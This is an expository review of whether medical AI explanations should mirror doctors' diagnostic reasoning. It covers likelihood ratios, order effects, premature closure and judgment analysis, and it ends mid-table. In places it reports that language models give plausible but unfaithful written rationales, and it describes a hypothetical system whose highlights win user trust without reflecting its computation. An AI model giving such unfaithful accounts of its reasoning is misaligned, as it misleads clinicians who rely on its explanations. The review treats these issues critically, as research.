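# Doctors' diagnostic reasoning as a model for explanations from medical AI

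## What does it mean to model an AI's explanation on a doctor's reasoning?

Medical AI systems estimate how likely a disease is, sort patients by risk, or mark suspicious areas on a scan. Many of them do this through calculations that no doctor can follow. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such outputs understandable, and some of its researchers think an AI should give its reasons as a doctor would, emphasizing the same findings in the same order. Judging this idea takes knowledge of psychology, because doctors have some bad reasoning habits, and of computer science, because an explanation that suits a doctor may not describe what the AI computed.

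Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and his doctor uses CoDE-ACS, a real scoring system. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10,038 patients in Scotland and then checked it on 10,286 others from seven cohorts (*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, 2023). The system uses the blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle, and twelve other items, including age, sex, hours since the pain began and signs on the electrocardiogram (the recording of the heart's electrical activity). From these it calculates a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. A score below 3 is low, and 61 or more is high. If the man scores 72, the doctor learns that the probability is high, and can look up that about three quarters of the patients who scored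 in the high band on arrival did have a heart attack.

A colleague presenting the same man would offer something more like this:

> A 58-year-old man with high cholesterol has had oppressive chest pain for four hours, and it spreads to his right arm. He is sweating, and his chest wall is not tender. The electrocardiogram shows that too little blood is reaching the heart muscle. His first troponin is 90, above the limit of 34 for men. A heart attack is the most likely cause, but a tear in the aorta or a clot in the lung is still possible.

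Each item here is a *finding* (psychologists often say *cue*), a piece of information about a patient, such as a symptom, a laboratory value or part of their history. The *weight* of a finding is how much it changes a judgment. The three diseases at the end make up the *differential diagnosis*, the list of diseases that the doctor still considers possible. CoDE-ACS calculates the probability of only one disease, so even a complete account of its arithmetic would not include a differential diagnosis, which would have to come from another source.

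### The proposal and the interviews behind it

Xie, Chen and Gao (2019), in *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, hypothesised that doctors will find a system more explainable when it "speaks the language" of a doctor and "thinks like" one. They drew partly on earlier work about mental models, the pictures people form of how a device works. A user with a wrong picture misunderstands the device, so a system that works in a familiar way should be easier to understand and predict.

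Their own evidence was six interviews of about an hour each, in California in late 2018, with a pathologist, an orthopaedist, a neurologist, a family physician, a general physician and a cardiologist. When the researchers sorted the transcripts, ranking came out as the central task. A doctor with a pile of partly conflicting data has to decide what to believe and what to deal with first. Six considerations went into the ranking:

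- theoretical validity: how firmly theory, textbooks and guidelines connect a sign with a disease;
- severity of consequence: what could happen if the doctor sets the sign aside for now;
- time: how urgent the problem is, and what has to come first;
- expertise: how close the problem lies to the doctor's own specialty;
- risk avoidance: who carries the responsibility, including the relations between junior and senior doctors;
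- technical feasibility: how sensitive and reliable the measurement is.

Theoretical validity and technical feasibility bear on whether the patient has the disease. Severity and time bear on what to do next, so a doctor may rightly check for a torn aorta before a strained muscle, even when the strain is far more likely. Expertise and risk avoidance are about the doctor, and it is hard to see why a patient would want an AI to copy a doctor's risk avoidance.

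The interviewees also described large differences between doctors, which they called "styles". The orthopaedist said that some colleagues put the most severe possibility first and others the most likely one. The cardiologist knew doctors who trust images over everything else, but thought that what the patient says is usually the most important information. So there is no single way of reasoning for a system to copy. Xie and colleagues suggested an interface in which each doctor sets the priorities. They left open the important question of whether those settings would change the model's calculation or only how its reasons appear on the screen.

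The pathologist made the most concrete request. He said any machine should give "an evidence for the top reasons like in descending order", so that a doctor who disagrees can compare its reasons with his own. Otherwise, he would not know the reasons for the suggestion but would still be fully responsible.

None of this tests the hypothesis, because nobody in the study saw an explanation, whether in the order a doctor would follow or any other. The six doctors' reports about their habits are evidence of what they believe they do, and doctors have only limited insight into how much weight they actually give each piece of information.

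A year later, in *CheXplain*, the same group (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 39 doctors who order X-rays and 38 radiologists, then had six users, two of them medical students, try a prototype. It let them explore an AI's reading of a chest X-ray using marked areas, comparison images and the patient's earlier scans. The doctors who order X-rays often wanted outside information supporting the result (justification) more than an account of how the AI had reached it (explanation). Before using the prototype, five of the six users could not say why the AI had reached its result. Afterwards all six offered an account, but two wrongly believed that the AI had also analysed the earlier scans. The researchers recorded ratings and descriptions but did not measure whether anyone's diagnosis improved.

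Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues note in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) that the field has no agreed meaning for "explainability", and that some philosophers see no reason to demand explanations from an AI that doctors often cannot give themselves. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for years without knowing exactly how it worked. Pierce and colleagues think accuracy is usually enough to justify treating a patient now, while causal understanding matters for improving care later.

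They do insist that a system's terms have a clear and stable meaning, which bears on the "language" half of the hypothesis. A review they cite found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among the models that predict it. CoDE-ACS has a milder version of the problem. Its makers trained it on certain types of heart attack but left out type 2, in which the heart muscle runs short of oxygen because of another condition, such as anaemia or a very fast heartbeat. A doctor who reads a score of 72 as the chance of any heart attack is therefore misreading it, however well the reasons for it are explained.

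### Gathering, telling and weighing

The phrase "thinks like a doctor" conflates the order in which a doctor gathers findings, the order in which the doctor reports them to someone else, and the order of their importance to the doctor's judgment.

According to Maung (2016), in *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses*, doctors usually gather information from the patient's history first, then from the physical examination and test results. This order is largely a matter of practical convenience. A question takes seconds and a blood test takes longer, so a troponin result arrives late however important it is to the diagnosis.

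Medical students learn to present a case under standard headings, which Chan (2015) lists in *The oral case presentation*: chief complaint, history of the present illness, past history, family history, social history, physical examination, diagnostic impressions, management plan. The headings resemble the order in which the information was gathered, but the speaker composes the presentation afterwards, turning a conversation between two people into a formal monologue. Experienced doctors expect the speaker to adapt it to the case and the audience, and *Ten Practical Tips for a Successful Presentation* advises presenters to leave out unrelated detail and to say which important findings are absent. Chan reports that teachers of internal medicine look for, among other things, a structure that guides listeners to the speaker's own conclusion. A case presentation is therefore partly advocacy,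 which is a reason for some caution about using it as the template for a machine's account of itself.

The order of weight is what the pathologist asked for. To say what weight a finding *deserves*, one needs the *likelihood ratio*. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of the finding in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who do not. A ratio above 1 speaks for the disease and a ratio below 1 against it. Above 10 or below 0.1, the evidence is strong in most circumstances. The ratio enters the judgment through Bayes' theorem, which has a simple form when one works with odds, meaning the probability of the disease divided by the probability of its absence:

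posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those before the finding and the posterior odds those after it. The patients on whom Doudesis and colleagues checked CoDE-ACS provide an example. Of the 10,286, 1,299 had a heart attack of the kind the system predicts. That is a prior probability of 13%, or odds of 1,299 to 8,987, about 0.145. On arrival, 1,032 of the 1,299 (79%) had a troponin above the limit, and so did 590 of the other 8,987 (6.6%). The likelihood ratio is 79 divided by 6.6, roughly 12. Multiplying 0.145 by 12.1 gives posterior odds of 1.75, and 1.75/2.75 is a probability of 64%. In an American cohort where only 4% had a heart attack, the same ratio would lead to about 34%. (The 12 probably flatters troponin, since the doctors who settled the final diagnoses used troponin to do it.)

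What a doctor can see and hear is much weaker evidence than a troponin test. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) pooled 24 studies with 72,992 patients. The table lists its ratios for the man's findings and the ratio for troponin, in the order his doctor would learn them.

| Finding | Source | Likelihood ratio for a heart attack | Rank by weight |
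| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppressive pain | History | 1.39 | 4 |
| Pain spreading to the right arm | History | 3.95 | 2 |
| Sweating | Examination | 3.57 | 3 |
| Chest wall not tender | Examination | 1.23 | 5 |
| Troponin above the limit | Blood test | about 12 | 1 |

The oppressive pain is the first finding, but by itself it only raises the probability from 13% to 17%. The troponin comes last and matters most. An explanation that lists findings in the order the doctor gathered them would therefore start with the pain, while one that lists them from most to least important would start with the troponin. Either could be described as following the doctor's reasoning.

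The ranks are somewhat uncertain. The confidence intervals for the right arm (1.67 to 7.53) and for sweating (1.75 to 6.9) overlap almost entirely. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* reports a ratio of 6.39 for sweating that emergency staff observed themselves, from a British study by Body and colleagues. Multiplying all the ratios in the column would raise the man's probability from 13% to 98%, but this would be right only if the findings were independent of one another, both among people who have the disease and among people who do not.

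The rule works by multiplication, and a product is the same in any order, so the order in which the same findings arrive should not change the final judgment. If it does, that change is an *order effect*.

Few doctors do this arithmetic at the bedside. They rely on *heuristics*, shortcuts for reaching a judgment from part of the available information, such as treating chest pain as muscular whenever the chest wall is tender. Using a heuristic is not in itself a mistake, and some work well. A *bias* is a systematic error in one direction, such as putting the risk too low in one woman after another. Estimates that scatter evenly above and below the truth contain errors but no bias.

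### Plausible and faithful explanations

An AI's explanation can take several forms. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input, such as troponin or age, contributed to the model's output. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution drawn on an image, marking the areas that influenced the model. A *written rationale* is a language model's explanation, in sentences, of its own answer. Developers can also combine these forms. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), a language model puts the feature attributions of a separate prediction model into words.

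A feature attribution measures how much a finding affected a model's output, while a likelihood ratio compares how common the finding is in people with and without the disease. The two are easy to confuse because both look like the weight of a finding. In a badly trained model, a finding can have a large attribution even if it is just as common in healthy people as in sick ones.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader, here a doctor, and *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the model's output. The case of the man with chest pain shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. CoDE-ACS uses whether a patient has chest pain, but it has no inputs for whether the pain is oppressive, where it spreads, whether the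 patient is sweating or whether the chest wall is tender. A doctor would probably find the colleague's version more convincing because it includes all four details, but it is wrong to include them in an explanation of the number 72, because none of them can have affected the calculation.

The ordinary medical use of the word "explanation" helps to hide the difference between explaining a patient's condition and explaining a model's output. As Maung points out, a doctor infers the diagnosis from the findings, and the diagnosis in turn explains the findings. For example, heart failure explains why a patient is breathless and has swollen legs. A good case presentation can explain the patient's condition in this way and seem to explain why the model's output was 72 and not 20, without actually doing so.

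Jacovi and Goldberg argue that doctors cannot judge for themselves whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

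Researchers can test an explanation by erasing the inputs it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass such tests perfectly, since any summary of a calculation loses something. They prefer to measure how faithful each method is rather than classify it as faithful or not.

Written rationales need particular care because they sound like a doctor talking. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that commercial language models often gave plausible but weakly faithful explanations on medical questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares the danger to that of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice exams, and the good marks hide how little the student reasoned.

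A habit of doctors is worth copying into an AI's explanation only if it leads doctors to better diagnoses and copying it leaves the explanation faithful. Even then, only trials with doctors can show whether the explanation helps at the bedside. A habit can also meet one condition and fail the other. Paying attention to sweating helps doctors diagnose heart attacks, because sweating changes the odds of one, but citing it would make any explanation of CoDE-ACS unfaithful. Conversely, if a model has learned a prejudice from doctors' past decisions, an explanation could report it faithfully even though the prejudice leads to worse diagnoses.

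## In what order do doctors take in findings, and does the order change the diagnosis?

A doctor who hears that a 58-year-old man has chest pain thinks of possible diseases, such as a heart attack, before seeing a blood test. These early ideas affect what the doctor asks next and how the doctor understands the answers. So the order of the findings may change the diagnosis, although under Bayes' theorem it should make no difference.

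### Hypotheses and illness scripts

*Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) gave the first influential psychological account of diagnosis. It holds that a doctor with a difficult case thinks of a few possible diseases early on and uses them to decide what to look for. Each hypothesis predicts further findings. If a man is having a heart attack, his troponin should rise over the next few hours. If he has a torn aorta, his blood pressure may differ between his arms. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) describes this kind of diagnosis as a guided search for the predicted findings. Experienced doctors form their hypotheses quickly, while some novices have trouble getting beyond collecting data.

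For *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) watched 18 family physicians and 19 general internists in 62 encounters with simulated patients, then reviewed the recordings with them. The doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and asked questions to help choose between them, rather than working through a standard list of questions first. Doctors therefore usually follow the order of history, examination and tests only roughly, and the order of findings within it depends on which diseases they already suspect.

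Doctors' early guesses often include the correct diagnosis. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care visits. In 78%, the patient's main complaint was enough for the doctor to think of the correct diagnosis, and in another 16% the history led to it. The physical examination and rapid laboratory tests rarely led doctors to think of the correct diagnosis, but they helped eliminate others. These percentages measure how often doctors thought of the correct diagnosis, which is easier than settling on it.

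Critics doubted that doctors were testing hypotheses. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes Christine McGuire's 1985 objection that if a diagnosis "pops" into a doctor's head within moments, the doctor is probably matching a pattern. Elstein later accepted part of the criticism. He and Schwarz point out that good and bad diagnosticians both test hypotheses, so the method cannot explain the difference between them, and knowledge of the particular field matters more.

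Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990) proposed in *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* that experienced doctors rely on *illness scripts*, mental descriptions of typical or even actual patients with a disease. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* lists a script's three parts as enabling conditions, fault and consequences. For a heart attack, the enabling conditions include age and high cholesterol, the fault is a lack of blood to part of the heart muscle, and the consequences include chest pain, sweating and a raised troponin. A few findings can bring the whole script to mind, and the doctor then checks whether the rest of it fits the patient.

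According to Schmidt and colleagues, scripts contain relatively little about the biological causes of symptoms. Reasoning through causes is typical of students without clinical experience. Scripts also differ between doctors, because doctors build them from the patients they have seen. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* gives this as the reason experts often approach similar problems differently. These differences in scripts may also partly explain the "styles" that Xie and colleagues heard about in their interviews.

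Psychologists disagree about whether doctors compare a new patient with individual patients they remember or with an abstract prototype. Elstein and Schwarz find evidence for both. For example, the location of a rash can affect the diagnosis even when location should be irrelevant, which suggests that doctors are remembering particular patients.

Elstein and Schwarz reconcile the accounts by saying that doctors recognise easy cases and test hypotheses systematically in hard ones. Whether a case is easy depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience. Many psychologists describe a similar mix with *dual-process theory*, which contrasts fast, intuitive thinking with slow, analytical thinking. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* that later research found errors in both kinds of thinking, not just the fast kind, so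 the distinction explains less about misdiagnosis than psychologists once hoped.

### What doctors say while they think

In *Sequence matters*, Soh, Konopasky and colleagues (2020) analysed 60 think-aloud transcripts from 30 physicians, who each voiced their thoughts while working on two cases. They looked for 26 reasoning tasks in four categories: framing the problem, diagnosis, management and reflection. The tasks followed a general sequence, as the researchers had expected.

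One of the two cases included a "contextual factor", something in the situation that complicates the doctor's work. Such factors could distort the usual sequence and led the more experienced physicians to reason more like the less experienced ones.

*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a narrative review, describes similar studies. In one, 25 physicians watched videos of consultations in which the patient spoke little English, was emotionally volatile, suggested a wrong diagnosis or had unusual symptoms. Physicians who faced two of these complications at once were more likely to miss key information. The researchers suspected that the complications had overloaded the physicians.

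So the usual sequence is easily disrupted, and a designer who copied it would be copying how doctors reason when undisturbed. But these studies describe the order of reasoning tasks, and transcripts cannot show whether a doctor would have reached a different diagnosis if the findings had arrived in a different order. Testing this requires an experiment in which different doctors receive the same findings in different orders.

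### The same findings in two orders

*Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment on whether the order of findings changes a diagnosis. The researchers gave 400 randomly selected family physicians a short written case about a young woman with pain on urinating, and 315 returned usable answers. All first read her main complaint and estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection. One group then read her history and physical examination, which supported an infection, followed by the laboratory results, which did not. The other group read the laboratory results first and the history and examination last. Both groups estimated the probability again after each piece of information.

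| | Laboratory results last | History and examination last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate after the main complaint | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| The same as odds | 2.068 | 2.106 |
| Average final estimate | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| The same as odds | 1.037 | 1.445 |
| Implied likelihood ratio of all the later evidence | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last row shows the likelihood ratio that would produce the change, calculated by rearranging Bayes' theorem to divide the final odds by the starting odds. The doctors who read the laboratory results last acted as if the evidence halved the odds of an infection, compared with a cut of only about a third from the same evidence for those who read the history and examination last.

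The case alone does not establish the correct ratio, so either group may have been closer to the truth, but they cannot both have been right. If both groups had used the same ratio, whether 0.50 or 0.69, their final estimates would have differed by about half a percentage point. They differed by 8.2 points (p = 0.03).

These are group averages, and the odds of an average estimate are not the average of the individual doctors' odds. The values 0.50 and 0.69 therefore do not describe any particular doctor, and some doctors may have ignored the order entirely. Bergus and colleagues also compared the average likelihood ratios implicit in the doctors' estimates, and found that the doctors gave the history and examination more weight when these came last (p = 0.04). A difference of 8 points would change the prescription only if the doctor's threshold for giving antibiotics lay between the two estimates.

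Two earlier experiments by overlapping teams found the same tendency, which psychologists call a *recency effect*. In Bergus, Chapman and colleagues' 1995 study, *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, family physicians read a patient's past medical history either first or last. Those who read it first considered it much less significant, and the two groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis. But the main source of error in both groups was their estimate of how likely the disease was before the test results, not the order of the information.

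In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), Chapman, Bergus and Elstein gave physicians the case of a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological disturbance that had passed, and a normal brain scan. The physicians estimated the probabilities of a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain) and of a brain tumour. Lung cancer can spread to the brain, so the history makes a tumour more likely. Both more and less experienced physicians gave lower estimates for the ischaemic attack when they read about the cancer at the end than when they read about it at the beginning.

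Chapman and colleagues were also testing the *belief-adjustment model*, a theory that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992. In the model, people hold a current estimate and adjust it as evidence arrives. A simplified version shows how this can produce a recency effect. Suppose that a supporting finding closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current estimate and 100%, while a contrary finding removes a fixed fraction of the estimate itself. Take a starting estimate of 67.6% for the woman with the possible infection, and let the history and examination close a quarter of the gap and the laboratory results remove a third of the estimate:

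- history and examination first: 67.6% rises to 75.7%, then falls to 50.5%;
- laboratory results first: 67.6% falls to 45.1%, then rises to 58.8%.

These results are close to the averages from the 1998 experiment, but that isn't evidence for the model, because two freely chosen fractions can easily fit two numbers. The model does show how an order effect can arise even when someone applies the same rule to every finding. Contrary evidence lowers the estimate more when it is high, because there is more to remove, and supporting evidence raises it more when it is low, because the gap to close is larger.

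The full model predicts a recency effect only when people give an estimate after each finding. When they give a single judgment at the end, it predicts a *primacy effect*, in which early evidence counts for more. Chapman and colleagues tried both procedures and found a recency effect in both, which contradicts the model's prediction for single judgments.

Elstein and Schwarz also say that doctors often revise their estimates less than Bayes' theorem requires and so stay too close to where they started. This is compatible with recency, since a doctor can change an estimate too little overall and still let the latest finding account for too much of that change.

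Order can also affect the accuracy of doctors' first diagnosis without affecting that of their final one. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy* (2022), Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues gave 52 Dutch cardiology residents twelve deliberately ambiguous cases of chest pain. In each case, 24 residents read the history first and 28 saw the electrocardiogram first. They gave a diagnosis after the first item and another after seeing both. On a scale from 0 to 1, residents who began with the history scored 0.73 at first and 0.75 at the end, while those who began with the electrocardiogram rose from 0.49 to 0.74.

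The final scores were therefore almost equal, although an experiment with 52 residents could have missed a difference of several points. The order did affect speed. Residents who already knew the history read the electrocardiogram in 40 seconds on average, and the others took 64. Both groups spent about the same time on the history. Tio and colleagues suggest that the history brings to mind a few relevant scripts, which the electrocardiogram can then confirm, whereas an electrocardiogram alone leaves many diseases to consider.

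Residents who spent longer on the second item also improved their diagnoses more. This is weak evidence that reading slowly improves a diagnosis, because the correlation appears to combine the two groups, and one group's second item was the history, which took longer to read and was more informative.

### A misleading finding at the start

These experiments all reordered findings that were relevant to the case. The results differ when the finding is a distraction. In *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2014) studied salient findings that doctors strongly associate with a particular disease but that are unrelated to the patient's actual problem. They gave 72 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam six simple and six complex cases, with the distracting finding near the beginning, near the end or absent. In the complex cases, the distraction made diagnoses much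 less accurate when it came near the beginning, but had no significant effect near the end.

Al Essa and colleagues used the same method with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer who had drunk heavily for years had pain in the upper abdomen. His enlarged, irregular liver and his blood tests pointed to cirrhosis, but he had also had an operation for prostate cancer five years before, a distraction that could lead students to diagnose a return of the cancer. Each student diagnosed twelve cases: four with a distraction at the start, four with one at the end and four without one. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

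| Position of the distracting finding | Residents' accuracy, complex cases (Mamede and colleagues) | Students' accuracy (Al Essa and colleagues) | Students' errors that followed the distraction | Students' reading time per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 seconds |
| At the start | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 seconds |

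Comparing cases that have the distraction at the start with cases that have it at the end separates the effect of order from the effect of adding a finding. For the residents, the difference between 0.18 and 0.36 was large and statistically significant. For the students, the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 was not significant, and the distraction misled them about equally often in both positions. Its position may still have affected the students, because Al Essa and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 0.15, and students who scored only 0.27 without any distraction had little room to do worse.

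The reading times are the new part of the study. Researchers had long suspected *premature closure*, in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis early and gives later findings too little attention, but they had usually inferred it from errors. Al Essa and colleagues reasoned that students who had settled on a diagnosis early would read faster, while students torn between two diagnoses would read more slowly. The students read about 11% faster with the distraction at the start than without it. Putting the distraction at the end did not significantly change their reading time.

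This fits premature closure, although Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea. The researchers also encouraged haste by describing a busy emergency room, asking the students to work as quickly as possible and telling them that "the first impression is often correct". The participants were preclinical students with a mean age of 20.6, so the size of the effect may be different for experienced doctors with more time.

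Tio's residents read the electrocardiogram faster when they knew the patient's history, and they were just as accurate in the end, so faster reading is not always a bad sign. An early idea of the diagnosis saves time because the reader knows what to look for, and it does harm mainly when it is wrong. A developer who measured only how quickly doctors read an explanation could not tell whether they were reading efficiently or had stopped considering alternatives.

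Al Essa and colleagues see the misleading finding and the reader's lack of knowledge as the root of the problem, rather than premature closure. In other experiments they cite, the biases disappeared when doctors knew enough about the diseases, especially about the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases from each other.

### How a leading diagnosis distorts later findings

A doctor can read every finding carefully and still misjudge it. Psychologists use the term *information distortion* for people's tendency to interpret new evidence as favouring the conclusion they already lean towards. In medicine, the same symptom would seem to support heart failure when the doctor suspects heart failure, and lung disease when the doctor suspects lung disease.

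In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2012), Kostopoulou, Russo, Keenan and colleagues gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. Each case began with a "steer", information that favoured one diagnosis, followed by neutral findings. After each neutral finding, the physicians rated which diagnosis it supported and updated their overall belief. To learn how doctors judge the same findings when they don't already favour a diagnosis, the researchers had a control group of 36 other physicians rate them in random order, outside the cases.

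Distortion is the difference between a physician's rating and the control group's average, counted as positive when it favours the physician's leading diagnosis. Suppose the control group's average rating for a symptom is 0 on a scale from −10 (favours lung disease) to +10 (favours heart failure). A physician who rates the symptom +2 has a distortion of 2 if they suspect heart failure and −2 if they suspect lung disease.

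The physicians distorted the neutral findings, and did so more when they believed more strongly in the leading diagnosis. Distortion averaged 1.04 among those with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the less experienced. At the end of the third case, the researchers added findings that contradicted the steer. Of the physicians who had initially followed the steer, 56% stayed with it, and those who had distorted more were more likely to stay. Whether staying was a mistake depends on how strong the contradicting findings were compared with the earlier ones. But distorting neutral findings is an error by definition, since it gives weight to evidence that should have none.

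The rating scale researchers use also affects what they find. A single scale between two diagnoses cannot show whether a physician is overrating the favourite or underrating its rival, so some studies use a separate scale for each diagnosis. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) compared the two methods in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, with 50 family physicians who thought aloud while rating findings. Physicians were equally likely to overstate the support for their leading diagnosis with either method, but the type of scale affected how much they understated the support for the rival. The direction of a distortion score is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

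Doctors in practice choose which questions to ask, but Kostopoulou's physicians could not choose which findings they saw. In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) let 148 family physicians choose their findings. Each physician read a brief description of a patient who could have either a common, harmless condition or a rare, serious one. They picked the more likely diagnosis, clicked labelled buttons to reveal further findings, and stopped when they felt ready. The available findings could not rule out the serious disease, so the patient needed a referral to a specialist.

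Physicians' first choice of diagnosis strongly predicted their last (odds ratio 4.78), and a statistical analysis attributed this entirely to how they distorted the findings in between. Among physicians who ended with the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who ended with the serious one. The two groups had looked at similar numbers of findings, so requiring doctors to gather more information would not obviously have helped.

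A first impression can also change which questions a doctor asks. *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* (2017) reports that when family physicians mentioned cancer at the start, they had about five times the odds of later diagnosing it and twice the odds of making an appropriate referral. The number of questions they asked about cancer accounted for 29% of the link between first impression and diagnosis. The early idea was useful here because it led doctors to look for a disease they might otherwise have missed.

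### Why the results differ, and what they mean for an explanation

Some of these experiments found that late findings count for more, and others that early ones do, probably in part because the tasks differed. In the 1996 and 1998 experiments, physicians estimated the probability of diseases that the researchers had named. They could not forget the urinary infection, because the researchers kept asking about it. Mamede's residents and Al Essa's students had to come up with their own diagnosis. In that task, the first findings can determine which script comes to mind, and a doctor who never thinks of cirrhosis cannot weigh the evidence for it.

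However, the distortion experiments did name the competing diagnoses, and early information still had a lasting influence. The 2012 experiment also differed from the infection case because it deliberately steered participants towards one diagnosis first, then gave them neutral findings, which are easy to read either way. A clearly negative laboratory result is harder to reinterpret. A recency effect therefore seems more likely when the late evidence is clear, and a primacy effect when a strong first impression is followed by ambiguous evidence. No experiment described here varied both conditions, so this is only a plausible reading of the results.

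In *Primacy effects in clinical judgments of contingency*, Curley, Young and colleagues (1988) had people judge from a series of cases how closely two things went together. Early cases influenced their judgments more, apparently because attention faded. The effect shrank when the researchers warned medical students that they would have to recall how often each kind of case had occurred. Judging a series of cases is different from diagnosing one patient, but the result suggests that readers may stop paying attention before the end of a long explanation.

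More experience went with less distortion in the 2012 study, but Chapman and colleagues found a recency effect in experienced physicians too. Each pattern also comes largely from one group of researchers using its own kind of written case. Bergus and Chapman worked on all three studies that found recency, and Schmidt worked on both experiments with distracting findings. Elstein and Schwarz caution that psychologists have concentrated on doctors' mistakes because mistakes reveal how thinking works, and that nobody has established how common these errors are in practice. They believe that expert reasoning is usually right.

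Designers of AI explanations therefore cannot treat a doctor's usual order as a neutral default. Suppose the man with chest pain actually has a torn aorta, which can also raise troponin. If the explanation begins with his troponin of 90, the doctor might think only of a heart attack and dismiss a difference in blood pressure between the man's arms. Beginning with the history might avoid this, or it might put some other misleading detail first. Putting the contrary evidence last could give it extra weight if a recency effect applies, but a doctor who has already made up their mind might discount it.

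The timing of the explanation also matters. If it appears after the doctor has examined the patient, all of it is late information. An explanation or a list of suggested diagnoses shown before the examination may work like the steer in Kostopoulou's experiment. Language models can also change their answers when the order of the findings changes, so the explanation itself may depend on that order.

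As a precaution, the AI can name the main alternative early, before the doctor commits to one disease, and put the findings that distinguish the two diagnoses side by side. It can also state how strong each finding is, so that position is not the only clue to importance. The results on knowledge and distraction make this approach reasonable, but it still needs testing because the experiments above used case descriptions, not AI explanations.

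To test whether order matters, a developer can adapt the method of Bergus and colleagues by randomly assigning doctors to read the same explanation in one of two orders and comparing their final estimates. If the estimates differ, the order has influenced the doctors. The developer then needs cases with known diagnoses to find out which order leads to fewer mistakes.

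## Can doctors say which findings decided their judgment?

The quickest way to learn how much weight doctors give each finding is to ask them, as Xie and colleagues did in the interviews behind their proposal. This works only if doctors know which findings influenced their judgment. Psychologists have compared doctors' accounts with their actual judgments and found the accounts partly accurate. The doctors' most common mistake is to name findings that made little or no difference.

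### How judgment analysis works

*Judgment analysis* uses a long series of a doctor's judgments to infer how much weight the doctor gives each finding, without asking for reasons. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) used it to study how 35 general practitioners (GPs) in and around Plymouth, England, decided whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug.

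The researchers invented 130 patients and described each by the same 13 findings, including cholesterol level, age, smoking, diabetes and family history of heart disease. A computer picked the values at random, so the findings were almost unrelated. In real life, overweight people have diabetes more often than others, so a researcher who saw a doctor treating overweight diabetics could not tell which of the two findings had mattered. Many of the invented patients had one without the other.

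Each doctor saw the patients one at a time on a screen and clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe. The researchers then fitted a linear regression for each doctor separately. This is a formula that predicts the ratings from the findings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

The x's are the patient's findings, written as numbers. b₀ is a constant, and the other b's are weights fitted to bring the predictions as close as possible to the doctor's real ratings. These weights are the doctor's *tacit policy*. Afterwards an interviewer asked the doctor how much each finding had influenced the decisions, from 0 to 10, and in which direction. The answers are the doctor's *stated policy*.

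Because the findings are measured in different units, the researchers standardised the fitted weights, which could then range from −1 to 1. The average weight for cholesterol was 0.38. Suppose a doctor has that weight and gives ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points. If two patients differ only in that one's cholesterol is one standard deviation higher (roughly 0.46 millimoles per litre in these cases), that patient's predicted rating is 0.38 × 20, or 7.6 points, higher. With a weight of 0.06, the average for family history, a difference of one standard deviation in that finding would change the predicted rating by 1.2 points.

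The table shows nine of the 13 findings. The stated weights come from 34 doctors and the tacit weights from the 33 who gave usable ratings. A minus sign means the finding counted against prescribing.

| Finding | Median stated weight | Average tacit weight | Doctors with a significant tacit weight (for / against prescribing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cholesterol level | 9 | 0.38 | 31 / 0 |
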